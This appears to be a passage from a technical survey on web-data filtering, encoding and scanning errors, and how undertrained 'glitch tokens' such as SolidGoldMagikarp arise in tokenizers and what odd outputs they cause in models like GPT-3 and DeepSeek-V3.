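Most filters remove many kinds of low-quality documents, including spam, keyword lists and page menus, so a gain from filtering does not measure the harm of mojibake alone. In *Olmo 3*, for example, rule-based filters remove 76% of the web text, and encoding errors can account for only a small part of that. When the developers tested rules borrowed from MADLAD, a multilingual corpus, only two improved the data. One targets sentences with many capitalised words, and the other matches typical junk patterns from a list.

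With a fixed training budget, filtering usually helps. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compared Gemma 3 models of several sizes, each trained on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets. Models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight tests than models trained on a random sample. The web has far more than 172 billion tokens, so a developer with that budget loses little by being selective.

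Stricter or more elaborate filtering isn't always better, as *FineWeb2* reports for C4's filters. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a pipeline that combined rules with model-based filters gave about the same performance as rules alone but kept twice as much high-quality text, which matters most where text is scarce. *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean model, calls filtering strictness particularly critical for Korean because it has much less text than English. Even so, removing redundant text improved the model more than adding data did.

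Mohri and colleagues make the strongest case against filtering. Besides adding junk, they compared their 670 million tokens of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of the same text:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| At least two occurrences of common English words | 50.4% |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
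| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

Researchers trained models of different sizes on unfiltered text and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the data as often as was useful, and measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text. With little computing power, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. In models with at least 330 million parameters, it gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions after enough training.

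The result held for larger samples, up to 10 billion tokens, but the required training grew quickly. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed about one pass through its data to overtake one trained on RefinedWeb when the unfiltered sample had 670 million tokens, three passes when it had 2 billion, and ten when it had 10 billion. Extending the trend to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite, from 2025.

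This is a long extrapolation, from 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many. The researchers expect filtering to remain important when computing power is limited, and they did not test post-training or the mixture-of-experts designs that many large models use. Their unfiltered text also contained little of the damage caused by a bug in Common Crawl's older plain-text files, because it was freshly extracted from the HTML.

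### Experiments on encoding and scanning errors

No published experiment seems to have pretrained a language model on the same web text with and without its encoding errors. The closest is a small study of translation into Limbum, a language of Cameroon. Babalola, Ankeli and Ntohsi (2026) found in *Tone Generation in an Unsupported Language* that most of their Limbum text relied on an old font that displayed standard accented characters as Limbum letters. The text stored *ɛ* as *á* and *ŋ* as *ñ*. The font was in effect its own encoding, so any program without it read the text as mojibake.

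The researchers converted the text to proper Unicode and fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter translation model on each version, using about 7,000 sentence pairs. They converted the output of the models trained on the old encoding to Unicode, then scored all the output from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.

| | Old font encoding | Unicode |
|---|---|---|
| Translation score | 43.6 | 44.3 |
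| Correct tone marks, among correctly translated words | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| Tokens per word with tone marks | 2.05 | 1.86 |

The difference in score was clearly significant in only one of three training runs. About half of the difference came from quotation marks, which the models trained on the old encoding could not produce. These models had learned the disguised letters almost as well as the real ones, but they produced about 135 stray tone marks per run that no converter could fix.

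The damage to measurement was greater. The same translations scored 45.8 in the old encoding instead of 43.6, because each tone mark counted as an extra matching letter. A developer who looked only at the scores might have concluded the corrupted text was better. These results come from fine-tuning one model on text with a consistent substitution that kept all the information. They are not evidence about replacement characters, or about a corpus in which only some documents are garbled.

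Scanning errors seem to do more harm, though the evidence predates today's much larger models. *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (2022) trained pairs of identical models from scratch in Dutch, English, French and German, one on scanned text and the other on a hand-corrected copy. It then checked, for each word, whether both models represented the same other words as most similar to it. Agreement fell steeply where the scans were poor. BERT and ALBERT, two early transformers, were often less resilient than the simpler word2vec models. The study did not test whether the models became worse at any practical task.

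### How much to remove

Removing corrupted text is most clearly worthwhile for small models and limited training budgets, because every garbled token takes the place of a useful one. Garbled text also tends to need more tokens than clean text, as the Limbum example shows. Long repeated runs are worth removing at any model size, because they contain almost nothing to learn and can destabilise training.

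One argument for keeping some noise is that users' own text is messy. *Language ID in the Wild* reports that training data for language classifiers can be "too clean" for the web. Many keyboards lack the Chechen letter palochka, and the project's Chechen training text had the digit 1 in its place, so the researchers warn that their classifier may handle the correct letter poorly. A model that has seen only one form of a text may struggle with another, which is a reason to include varied text but offers little support for keeping replacement characters or binary files.

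The stronger argument against filtering is that, in languages with little text, removing flawed text can easily do more harm than the errors would. Icelandic, for example, lost the largest share of its text in the Norwegian library's clean-up. In *OCR Improves Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2022), fine-tuning on scanned text significantly improved a leading translation model, despite the scanning errors.

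When the damage is reversible, developers can repair the text instead of keeping it as it is or deleting the document. Babalola and colleagues used a table of substitutions to reattach 102,442 tone marks to their vowels. Only 13 marks were left over, and they had to discard 13 verses. Developers could also use repair to test how much mojibake matters in pretraining. They could find documents with Latin or Arabic mojibake using the classifier by Kargaran and colleagues, then train one model on those documents as they are and another on repaired copies.

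## How junk strings get tokens of their own

BPE ranks candidate tokens by raw frequency. A string that occurs 10,000 times on one page counts as much as a word that occurs once on each of 10,000 pages, because the algorithm doesn't track where strings occur. A junk string can therefore get its own token if it is frequent in the tokenizer's training text. If the string is rare in the model's training text, the model has almost no examples from which to learn that token. Land and Bartolo attribute SolidGoldMagikarp and similar tokens to this mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's.

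### Mass repetition

SolidGoldMagikarp was the username of a member of r/counting, a Reddit forum where members count upwards together, one number per comment. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) did not know where the names came from when they first described the strange tokens on LessWrong, in *SolidGoldMagikarp*. A reader found several of them, including TheNitromeFan, Smartstocks and Adinida, in what appears to be the source code of a bot that updates the forum's leaderboard. davidjl123 topped the leaderboard with 163,477 posts, according to Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. Each comment contains a new number but appears under the same username whenever the same member posts, so a few prolific members can make their names more frequent than many ordinary words. The token is *davidjl*, without the 123, because GPT-2's tokenizer never merges letters with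 digits.

Software produces the same kind of repetition. Readers of the LessWrong post recognised *guiIcon* and *externalToEVAOnly* as property names from mods for Kerbal Space Program, a spaceflight game. *ForgeModLoader* appears in logs from modified copies of Minecraft, and *PsyNetMessage* appears in crash logs from the football game Rocket League. *BuyableInstoreAndOnline*, *isSpecialOrderable* and *catentry* occur in the HTML of a shop page for a dress. The Chinese spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary probably got there through repetition too.

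The *ÃÂ* tokens come from text that some program misread and saved over and over. GPT-2 has tokens for runs of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 of these characters. In *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, Lao Mein (2024) searched for the 64-character run, token 35496, in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. All 9,468 instances were from archive.org.

The lengths double because the most frequent pair in a long run is a token followed by a copy of itself. Merging that pair makes a token twice as long and leaves half as many tokens in the run, and the new token is again surrounded by copies of itself. The run in the *Ave Maria* description, which started as one apostrophe, contains 98,304 copies of *ÃÂ*:

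| Token length in characters | Tokens needed for the run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98,304 |
| 4 | 49,152 |
| 8 | 24,576 |
| 16 | 12,288 |
| 32 | 6,144 |
| 64 | 3,072 |

A single apostrophe would thus account for about a third of the 64-character tokens in OpenWebText. A 128-character token would have appeared only half as often as the 64-character one, presumably too rarely to be among GPT-2's 50,000 merges.

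### A single document

A single file can be enough to give a junk string its own token if the file repeats the string or the tokenizer's training sample is small. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, an open code model, to individual documents containing placeholder text, base-64 strings (binary data written as letters and digits) and a word list for the game Wordle.

*From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) analyzes the placeholder token, number 48263 of about 49,000, which looks like the name of a variable or function. Most of it is the dummy text "Lorem ipsum dolor", with *ipsum* misspelled as *ipum*. Other projects use the same dummy text, but the typo makes the token useless for them.

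BPE can only build such a string from shorter tokens, and each of those takes up a place in the vocabulary as well. A token can't occur in more code repositories than either of the two parts that BPE merged to make it. If *R* is the number of repositories in which a token occurs, then

$$R(\text{token}) \le \min\big(R(\text{left part}),\ R(\text{right part})\big)$$

The smallest parts of the placeholder are letter pairs found in all kinds of text. As the parts get longer, they become specific to the one document, and many of these are probably undertrained too.

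To see how early junk strings get tokens, Chizhov and colleagues trained a tokenizer on 36,052 files in 18 programming languages and recorded which repositories each merge came from. The first 5,000 merges produced *FHIR*, *PHPFHIR* and *HPFHIRConstants*, all from a single PHP project, and *chordie*, from a repository called guitartools. A larger sample would make it harder for one project to produce such early merges, though a sufficiently repetitive project still could.

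Chizhov and colleagues examined the 2% of StarCoder2's tokens whose embeddings looked most undertrained and found that 44% were whole or partial names of variables and functions. The proportion was around 1% or less in CodeGemma and Qwen2.5 Coder, which have vocabularies three to five times as large. Most of the suspicious tokens in those two models were words or characters in non-Latin scripts. These tokens are only suspected of being undertrained, and some may work perfectly well.

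### Leftover fragments

A fragment can be undertrained even when the word it comes from is common. GPT-2 has a token for *·practition* (the dot stands for a space), which puzzled Rumbelow and Watkins because it isn't a word. It is left over from the merges that produce *·practitioner* and *·practitioners*. In OpenWebText, *practitioner* occurs in 9,942 files and *practitioners* in 14,646, but Lao Mein found only 13 examples of the fragment on its own, mostly misspellings, line-break errors and forms such as *practitioning*.

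A misspelling can bring back the fragment *·practition* because the tokenizer applies its merges in the order it learned them. In *practitionerr*, it joins the last three letters into *err* (token 8056) before it can form *·practitioner* (token 32110), which leaves *·practition* and *err*. Correctly spelled words can also produce fragments. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Qwen tokenizer splits *democratically* into *·democr* and *atically*.

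Sun and colleagues measure how much of a token's use has gone to longer tokens. If the token occurs *F*₁ times in the finished text, and the tokens built from it occur *F*₂ times, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2}$$

The file counts for *·practition* give a ratio of roughly 13 in 24,600, or 0.05%. A low ratio alone would also flag useful pieces such as the prefix *re*, which is usually part of a longer token but can combine with hundreds of others. *LiteToken* therefore also measures the entropy of a token's neighbours on each side, which is high if many different tokens can appear there:

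$$S = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log p(s)$$

Here *p(s)* is the share of cases in which the neighbour is token *s*. The fragment *·includ* has few possible endings, and four equally common ones would give an entropy of 2. Sun and colleagues count a token as a leftover if its ratio is low and its entropy on at least one side is below a cut-off.

| Tokenizer | Cut-offs (ratio, entropy) | Leftovers among ASCII tokens |
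|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 0.25, 4 | 4.1% |
| Qwen | 0.25, 4 | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25, 4 | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.05, 3.5 | 8.0% |
| Llama 3 | 0.05, 3.5 | 8.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.05, 3.5 | 10.4% |

The last three tokenizers have different cut-offs because they use a modified form of BPE, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable. The counts come from English web text, so a piece that looks like a leftover may be useful in German or in program code.

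Most leftover fragments are probably harmless. In GPT-2, *·practition* and *ortunately*, found in 13 and 14 files of OpenWebText, behave like glitch tokens, but *·volunte*, found in 34, does not. Three tokens are too few to establish a threshold, but they suggest that a model needs very few examples to handle a fragment. GPT-4 and GPT-4o still have *·practition* in their vocabularies, but Lao Mein expects their much larger training corpora to contain enough misspellings for them to handle most such fragments.

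### Clues in the token numbers

A token's number can help identify a fragment without access to the model or its training data. In GPT-2, single bytes come first and each merge gets the next number, so tokens with higher numbers are generally rarer.

Suppose *TheNitrome* is nearly always followed by *Fan*. Once BPE has created the token *TheNitrome*, the pair *TheNitrome* + *Fan* is nearly as frequent as the pair BPE just merged. Few other pairs can have a count in between, so BPE merges this one almost immediately. *TheNitrome* and *TheNitromeFan* are in fact tokens 42089 and 42090. Likewise, *se* and *set* came from consecutive merges in the six-word example at the start.

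A wider gap means the shorter token had other uses. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up, groups tokens into nested families, such as *BuyableInstoreAndOnline* and the pieces inside it. Lao Mein noticed that the token numbers in this family are close together except for a small gap after *oreAnd*, and found that *oreAnd* also occurs in function names such as *IgnoreAndReturn*.

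The method misses fragments that several words share. The token *·practition* is number 17629, more than 6,000 places before *·practitioners* (24068) and more than 14,000 before *·practitioner* (32110). It was as frequent as the two words together, so its count was well above that of either word.

SolidGoldMagikarp also has a gap, with *GoldMagikarp* at number 42202 and *·SolidGoldMagikarp* at 43453. This is probably because the longer token starts with a space. Reddit pages show usernames both on their own and directly after "u/", where there is no space. The shorter token covers both forms, so it would have been more frequent and merged earlier. Lao Mein suggests instead that BPE processed more of the user's posts later, but BPE counts the whole text before every merge.

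Unrelated strings can also have close token numbers if they come from the same pages. *natureconservancy* (41380) and *assetsadobe* (41382) probably both come from the website of the Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity. But close numbers only show that the strings had similar frequencies, so Lao Mein needed other evidence to connect the two, such as the text GPT-2 produces after each token.

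### Configuration errors

Some tokens are missing from the training text because the tokenizer cannot produce them. Land and Bartolo call these tokens unreachable and find them by converting each token to text and running that text through the tokenizer. If the result differs from the original token, no input text can produce that token. Typical causes are configuration mistakes and conflicts between the learned merges and tokens that developers added by hand.

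Cohere's Command R model has about 1,400 unreachable tokens for emoji. More training data would not help, because the tokenizer would still split each of these emoji into other tokens.

Yi's tokenizer can in principle produce the tokens with a stray *n*, such as *nConsequently*, but they go unused if the model's own training text has proper line breaks.

### Borrowed tokenizers

If a mismatch between two bodies of text causes undertrained tokens, a model that borrows its tokenizer should have more of them. Land and Bartolo's counts fit this prediction well. For each model, they tested roughly the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and confirmed a token as undertrained if the model could not repeat it.

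| Model | Tokenizer | Model's training text | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | GPT-2's web text | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | The Pile | 200 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | Synthetic text and filtered web pages | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX, built on the Pile | The Pile | 10 of 993 |
| Pythia | GPT-NeoX, built on the Pile | The Pile | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | GPT-NeoX, built on the Pile | Dolma, another open corpus | 178 of 993 |

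GPT-J and GPT-NeoX trained on the same corpus, but GPT-J, which borrowed GPT-2's vocabulary, has 20 times as many confirmed glitch tokens. Pythia and OLMo share a vocabulary but trained on different text, and OLMo has nearly 13 times as many. A mismatch between vocabulary and training text may not explain all of these differences, because the models also differ in size and training method. Phi-2 also uses GPT-2's vocabulary but has only half as many as GPT-J, either because its training text suits that vocabulary better or for some other reason.

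Matching the data does not eliminate the problem. *MUTANT* (2025), which describes a tokenizer for Indian languages, compares two vocabularies built from the same corpus. The first 90% is identical, but one vocabulary then continues with ordinary BPE while the other adds tokens that span several words. In otherwise similar models, the ordinary BPE vocabulary had far more tokens whose embeddings resembled those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training. By that stage, BPE has mostly rare pieces left to merge within words, while many common phrases are still available to become tokens.

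### Removed or merely rare

OpenAI has not published GPT-2's training text, and people disagree about why its models did not learn the usernames. Some readers of the 2023 post proposed that OpenAI had filtered out the counting threads after building the tokenizer. A comment consisting of one number would be an obvious thing to filter out, and the username would have been removed with it. Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer whose username *gmaxwell* is also a token, suspected that OpenAI or Reddit had deleted a flood of harassment aimed at him and a colleague. Another reader thought that the tokenizer's sample simply contained too many pages from a few websites, which would explain the missing usernames without any deletion.

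Lao Mein found a source for almost all glitch tokens, largely by searching OpenWebText, and therefore considers removal unlikely for most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because OpenWebText is a reconstruction by other people and cannot show what OpenAI deleted from its own copy. However, the removal theory requires separate text for the tokenizer, or at least a round of cleaning between training the tokenizer and training the model, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 mentions no separate text.

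GPT-2 itself provides better evidence, because Land and Bartolo's test did not confirm SolidGoldMagikarp as undertrained there. The name probably appeared often enough in GPT-2's training data for the model to learn it. The well-known failures came from GPT-3, which reused GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on a much larger and different mix of text. A username from one forum could easily become too rare in that mix without anyone filtering it out. Individual names may still have been removed deliberately, but that can't explain a fragment like *·practition*, since nobody removed the word *practitioner*.

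## What models do with glitch tokens: documented cases

### How clustering led to the tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens by accident in January 2023. They were developing a method to compute which prompt will make a model produce a chosen word. The method adjusts embeddings in small steps, so it only works if tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings. To check this, they ran k-means clustering on the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J. K-means sorts points into a chosen number of groups, each centered on its average point, the centroid.

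Most of the groups made sense. The token nearest to each centroid should have been a typical member of its group, but the same few strings kept appearing, including *SolidGoldMagikarp*, *TheNitromeFan* and *cloneembedreportprint*, which were unrelated to the groups.

These strings lie near the centroid of the entire vocabulary. In GPT-J, the average token is 1.00 away from that central point and SolidGoldMagikarp only 0.06. Simple geometry explains why such a token would keep turning up. Suppose the members of a group are all at distance 1 from the central point, and the group's own centroid is at distance *r*. A typical member is then √(1 − *r*²) from the group's centroid, while a token at the central point is *r* away. The central token is closer if

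$$r < \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

which holds for any *r* below about 0.71. Only a group of very similar tokens has a centroid farther out than that. One central token can therefore be the nearest to many centroids, although k-means assigns it to a single group.

*SolidGoldMagikarp II* reports that the strange tokens in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, tend to lie as far from the central point as possible. The same search would probably have missed them in that model.

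Users were already discussing at least one of the tokens three days before the LessWrong post. In the thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one user suggested trying to get GPT-3 to repeat SolidGoldMagikarp. Another had noticed that text-davinci-002 reliably produced "disperse" instead, while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT produced "distribute".

### Asking GPT-3 to repeat a string

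Rumbelow and Watkins got "distribute" from ChatGPT too. For *TheNitromeFan* they got "182", and for *guiActiveUn* "reception". With most of the other strings, ChatGPT stopped after the opening quotation mark. The results also changed over time. ChatGPT first returned "Followers" for *Smartstocks*, then "406" a couple of weeks later, and after that nothing.

ChatGPT was changing daily and had no adjustable settings, so the researchers switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They worded the same request twelve ways, such as "Please can you repeat back the string", and set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks from its predictions. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable token.

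| Kind of response | String in the request | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | *DevOnline* | "dog" |
| Substitution of another glitch token | *EStreamFrame* | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| Evasion | several | "I can't hear you." |
| Appeal to authority | several | "You are not authorized to access this information." |
| Insult | *StreamerBot* | "You're a jerk." |
| Spelling out something else | *oreAndOnline* | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |

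The researchers estimated that about 15% of many thousands of outputs contained *newcom*, the start of "newcomer", for no apparent reason. GPT models can repeat *newcom*, so it is not a glitch token itself. GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no preference for it.

Identical requests at temperature zero should give identical outputs, but with glitch tokens they often didn't. A request to repeat *guiActiveUn* produced "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that rounding errors are the cause. The last digits of a long computation can vary between runs, and although this normally makes no difference, it can change the output when the top two candidates for the next token are almost tied. They couldn't check this because they had no access to GPT-3's internals.

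To count these tokens, they ran the whole vocabulary through davinci-instruct-beta and discarded the tokens it repeated correctly. They gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 tokens. They considered 133 of these "truly weird". The other 241 were mostly pieces of familiar words, which the models tended to complete, turning *bsite* into "website" and *ignty* into "sovereignty". The models could produce these pieces when the prompt made the task clearer, so the division between the two groups is a matter of judgement.

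A later, better-controlled test used the open models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Each prompt replaced the request with three examples of a string followed by its copy, and then the string to be copied.

| Model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% correct | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

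GPT-J copied every one of the nonsense strings used for comparison, though they had presumably never appeared in its training data, because its tokenizer splits such strings into short, common tokens. It fails when the whole string is a single token that hardly ever appeared in that data, not simply because the text is strange.

### The petertodd reports

The most widely discussed outputs involve *petertodd*, token 37444, which begins with a space. Watkins had noticed that small changes in wording could change the output completely, so he added "immediately!" to one of the requests. In about half the runs, davinci-instruct-beta spelled out "nothing is fair in this world of madness" with hyphens between the letters. In the rest, it repeated the letter *n* endlessly. The same wording produced nothing remarkable with other glitch tokens.

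In a follow-up, *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, Watkins (2023) examined thousands of outputs involving the glitch token *petertodd* and asked readers not to connect them with any real person of that name. When asked which Bible character was closest to *petertodd*, davinci-instruct-beta answered Satan in 75 of 250 runs, ahead of Judas with 22. For Harry Potter characters, the most common answer was Voldemort, and for *Doctor Who* characters it was the Master, with 151 of 250. When asked for a poem about *petertodd*, text-davinci-003 usually wrote about something else. Of 2,000 poems, 1,042 mentioned *Leilan*, another glitch token and the name of a character in a mobile game, while twelve (0.6%) mentioned *petertodd*.

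Some of the experiments had controls. Watkins repeated three questions with *petertogg*, an invented name, and *gmaxwell*, a glitch token that also comes from a Bitcoin developer's name, and counted how many answers from text-davinci-003 mentioned AI:

| Question | *petertodd* | *petertogg* | *gmaxwell* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would happen if it steered human civilisation? | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |
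| What do you get if you cross it with language? | about 35% | about 4% | 6% |
| Can you tell me something reassuring about it? | about 15% | none | none |

So the association was real, and specific to this token rather than common to odd names. Watkins argues that mathematics might explain why the token causes erratic behaviour but not why the behaviour takes this particular form. That seems too pessimistic, because a token's embedding is the same every time the model processes it. If a poorly trained embedding happens to resemble those of words for villains or machines, it will produce a consistent theme even if the model has no hidden character. Nobody could test this on GPT-3, because OpenAI never released its embeddings.

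The theme also depended on the model. With text-davinci-003, the Bible question produced the priest Melchizedek instead of Satan, and the *Star Wars* question produced C-3PO instead of an evil emperor. Some of the most alarming passages came from prompts into which Watkins had copied earlier strange output, such as a line calling *petertodd* "a self-modifying loop". A model trained to continue text will naturally produce more of the same. *petertodd* got this attention because its outputs were the most striking of more than a hundred tokens, so it is a poor guide to how the others behave.

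GPT-3 had probably seen the name at least occasionally, since some of the poems are about cryptocurrency.

### A new vocabulary for ChatGPT

On 14 February 2023, nine days after the first LessWrong post, ChatGPT stopped failing on these tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched the problem. Watkins (2024), in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, came to doubt this and thought it more likely that OpenAI had switched ChatGPT to a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens around that time. The new tokenizer splits *petertodd* into *·pet*, *erto* and *dd*, which the model handles normally, so the switch alone would explain everything users saw.

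The older GPT-3 models kept their vocabulary, but their behaviour changed as well. In early 2023, davinci-instruct-beta responded with the same obscene insult every time it was asked to repeat *?????-?????-*, and AI safety YouTuber Rob Miles recorded this in a video. By the end of the year, the model produced the insult in only about 3% of runs and repeated the string correctly in the rest. Watkins doesn't know why. OpenAI withdrew all the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, so outsiders can no longer rerun any of these experiments.

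Glitch tokens persisted with the new vocabulary. In June 2023, Willison reported that GPT-4 read *davidjl*, with a leading space, as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The token number he gives, 23282, is from GPT-2's vocabulary, so it isn't evidence about GPT-4's. But in a later study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which shares GPT-4's vocabulary, turned the same string into "justice". All four wrong answers begin with *j*, the second-to-last letter of the name, so the models may have learned a little about the token's spelling, but not enough to reproduce it.

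### Sorting the symptoms

That later study, *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, was the first attempt to classify such failures systematically. It covers seven models and three vocabularies, with 182,517 tokens in total. The researchers had each model repeat every token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. They ran each test five times at temperature zero and sorted the failures into five types. The percentages below are shares of the failures in the repetition task.

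| Symptom | Example | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | *wurden* → "werden" | 12.8% | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| Incapacity (the model declines) | a slur → an apology | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Hallucinatory completion | *davidjl* → "justice" | 9.7% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| Question repetition | *BundleOrNil* → "Of course! Here is the repeated string:" | 24.4% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
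| Random characters | *]!=* → "]=!=" | 53.2% | 72.4% | 29.7% |

The famous cases are mostly hallucinatory completions, which make up less than 1% of GPT-4's failures here. Random characters are far more common, but this category applies only to tokens without letters, so its share partly depends on how much punctuation and program code a vocabulary contains. In the spelling task, spelling mistakes were the most common symptom for five of the seven models. In the counting task, the researchers classified any wrong number as a hallucinatory completion, so every failure is of that type.

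This scheme has no category for some of the earlier observations, including ChatGPT's silence, outputs that vary between identical runs, and insults. The researchers did, however, get an insult from text-davinci-003 with a token made up mostly of question marks. They also found that answers to prompts with glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens.

In their clearest example, they asked text-davinci-003 the same question about the game studio Nitrome twice, once with a space after "the" and once without. With the space, the tokenizer split the name into *Nit* and *rome*, and the model answered about the studio. Without it, *TheNitrome* became a single token, and the model answered about curry.

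However, the study defines glitch tokens very broadly. A token counts if a model fails any of the three tasks, and counting letters is hard for a model that processes text as tokens rather than letters. The examples include the ordinary word *hierarchy*, which GPT-3.5 Turbo misspelled, and the German *wurden* ("were"). They also include the slur that GPT-4 declined to repeat, although the researchers' criteria exclude refusals on safety grounds. The total of 7,895 glitch tokens is therefore best read as a count of tokens that caused some kind of error.

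### DeepSeek

In January 2025, a LessWrong user searched for glitch tokens in DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, and in R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it (*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*). The user automatically prompted V3 twice to repeat each token, with slightly different instructions each time, then checked the failures by hand. The test covered 70,698 of the 128,000 tokens. The user had left out most of the rest because their byte-level stand-ins looked like broken Unicode, but a reader pointed out that most of those tokens decode normally.

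In many failures, V3 completed a fragment, as GPT-3 and ChatGPT had done. For example, *CHANTABILITY* became "MERCHANTABILITY", a word from software licences. Other tokens had no obvious correct reading. V3 read *Nameeee* as an arrow, an emoji or "MR", and a question about "John Nameeee" produced answers about John McCain and John the Baptist. It usually kept the first part of *FullEDMFunc* and replaced the rest, giving "FullMoon" or "FullDisclosure".

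A large group of the tokens came from Cebuano and other languages of the Philippines. The Cebuano word *kasarangang* means "moderate", and V3 sometimes turned it into "°C" or "temperature". The user suspects the cause is Cebuano Wikipedia, which often uses the word in descriptions of climate. If so, V3 had learned which words appear near the token but not how to write it.

R1 also failed in a new way. It sometimes treated *Nameeee* as the special marker that reasoning models use to close their intermediate steps before answering, which ended the reasoning early and left the model in a confused state. When a glitch token was the entire message, R1 often answered an arithmetic question that wasn't in the message. The user explored these cases by hand, so there are no rates for them, and at least one striking V3 output never appeared again.

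The test also missed some tokens because its prompt put them in quotation marks. For example, *_POSTSUPERSCRIPT* is a single token, but a quotation mark directly before it merges with the underscore, and the tokenizer splits the rest into harmless pieces. Without the quotation marks, the model consistently read it as the symbol ^. Many of the GPT-3 prompts also put the string in quotation marks, so a search with only one prompt format can miss tokens in any model.

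DeepSeek's V3.1, released in August 2025, had a different fault. It inserted the Chinese character 极 ("extreme") into unrelated output. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a programmer using the code editor Cursor reported that the model often added the character to file paths, which broke them. DeepSeek (2025) released an update called Terminus on 22 September and promised "no more random chars". DeepSeek's model card is more cautious and describes reducing "occasional abnormal characters". Neither the announcement nor the model card mentions 极 or gives a cause, so every explanation remains unconfirmed.

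There is little reason to call 极 a glitch token, because it is a common character that a model trained on so much Chinese must have seen very often. The problem was that it appeared in the output when nothing in the input called for it. Stray characters can also come from outside the model. In *Critical UTF-8 Corruption Issue (Replacement Character �)*, users of the Inkling model report replacement characters that appear only when they run it through one NVIDIA program, which works properly with other models.

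### An ordinary phrase in 2026

Glitch tokens are still a problem, and *GlitchPatch* (October 2026) proposes a way to repair them in a finished model. But people now use the word "glitch" for other failures too.

In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a LessWrong user reports that a short, ordinary English phrase makes Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 behave like a model without post-training. Claude continues the user's message as if it were unfinished, often inventing a whole conversation between a user and an assistant. When asked where the text came from, Claude attributes it to the user.

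Readers had mixed success reproducing this. One reproduced it in about 70% of attempts after correcting a punctuation mark. Another failed more than 30 times on Claude's website but succeeded through the API with both Opus 5 and Claude Fable. Some readers thought Anthropic had already fixed it on the website, and one suspected certain accounts were unaffected.

Nothing in these reports indicates a faulty token. The words are so common that their tokens must be among the best trained, and variations on the phrase also trigger the behavior. One reader suggests that the model loses track of who is speaking, which fits the outputs better. Strange output alone is not enough to diagnose a glitch token. That requires a comparison like the one with *TheNitrome*, where the text stays almost the same but the tokens change.

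### How often users meet them

People found nearly all the tokens in these reports by searching vocabularies for them. Such a search can prove that a model fails on a string, but users may rarely type that string. The 133 "truly weird" tokens make up about 0.3% of GPT-3's vocabulary and must make up a far smaller share of ordinary text, since they are rare almost by definition. The stray 极 did disrupt people's everyday work, but it probably wasn't a glitch token.

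*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* is the only one of these sources that directly estimates how often glitch tokens appear in text. The researchers counted the tokens that met their definition in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, and found that they made up between 2.1% and 3.4% of the text, averaged over the seven models. At 2.2%, a 500-token answer would contain eleven of them. Chatbots would be barely usable if each one caused a failure like SolidGoldMagikarp's. The figures are this high because the definition includes common words and punctuation that a model handles well in a sentence and only fails to spell or count in isolation. A realistic estimate would use a sample of real users' messages and count only the tokens that a model cannot repeat under any reasonable prompt.

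## Why rarely seen tokens stay meaningless, and how they are found

If a token never appears in the training text, training barely changes its input embedding but moves its output embedding far from its starting value. As a result, the model can neither recognise the token nor write it. Both embedding patterns show up in the model's weights (its learned numbers), so researchers can list suspect tokens without running the model.

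### What training does to an unseen token

When a token is absent from the text, its input embedding doesn't affect the loss, so the embedding's gradient is zero and training doesn't correct it.

Only weight decay can still change the row. In its usual form, it multiplies the row by 1 − ηλ at each step. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of all corrections, and λ is the strength of the decay. After *T* steps, the length of the row is

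$$\|e_T\| = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\,\|e_0\| \approx \exp(-\eta\lambda T)\,\|e_0\|$$

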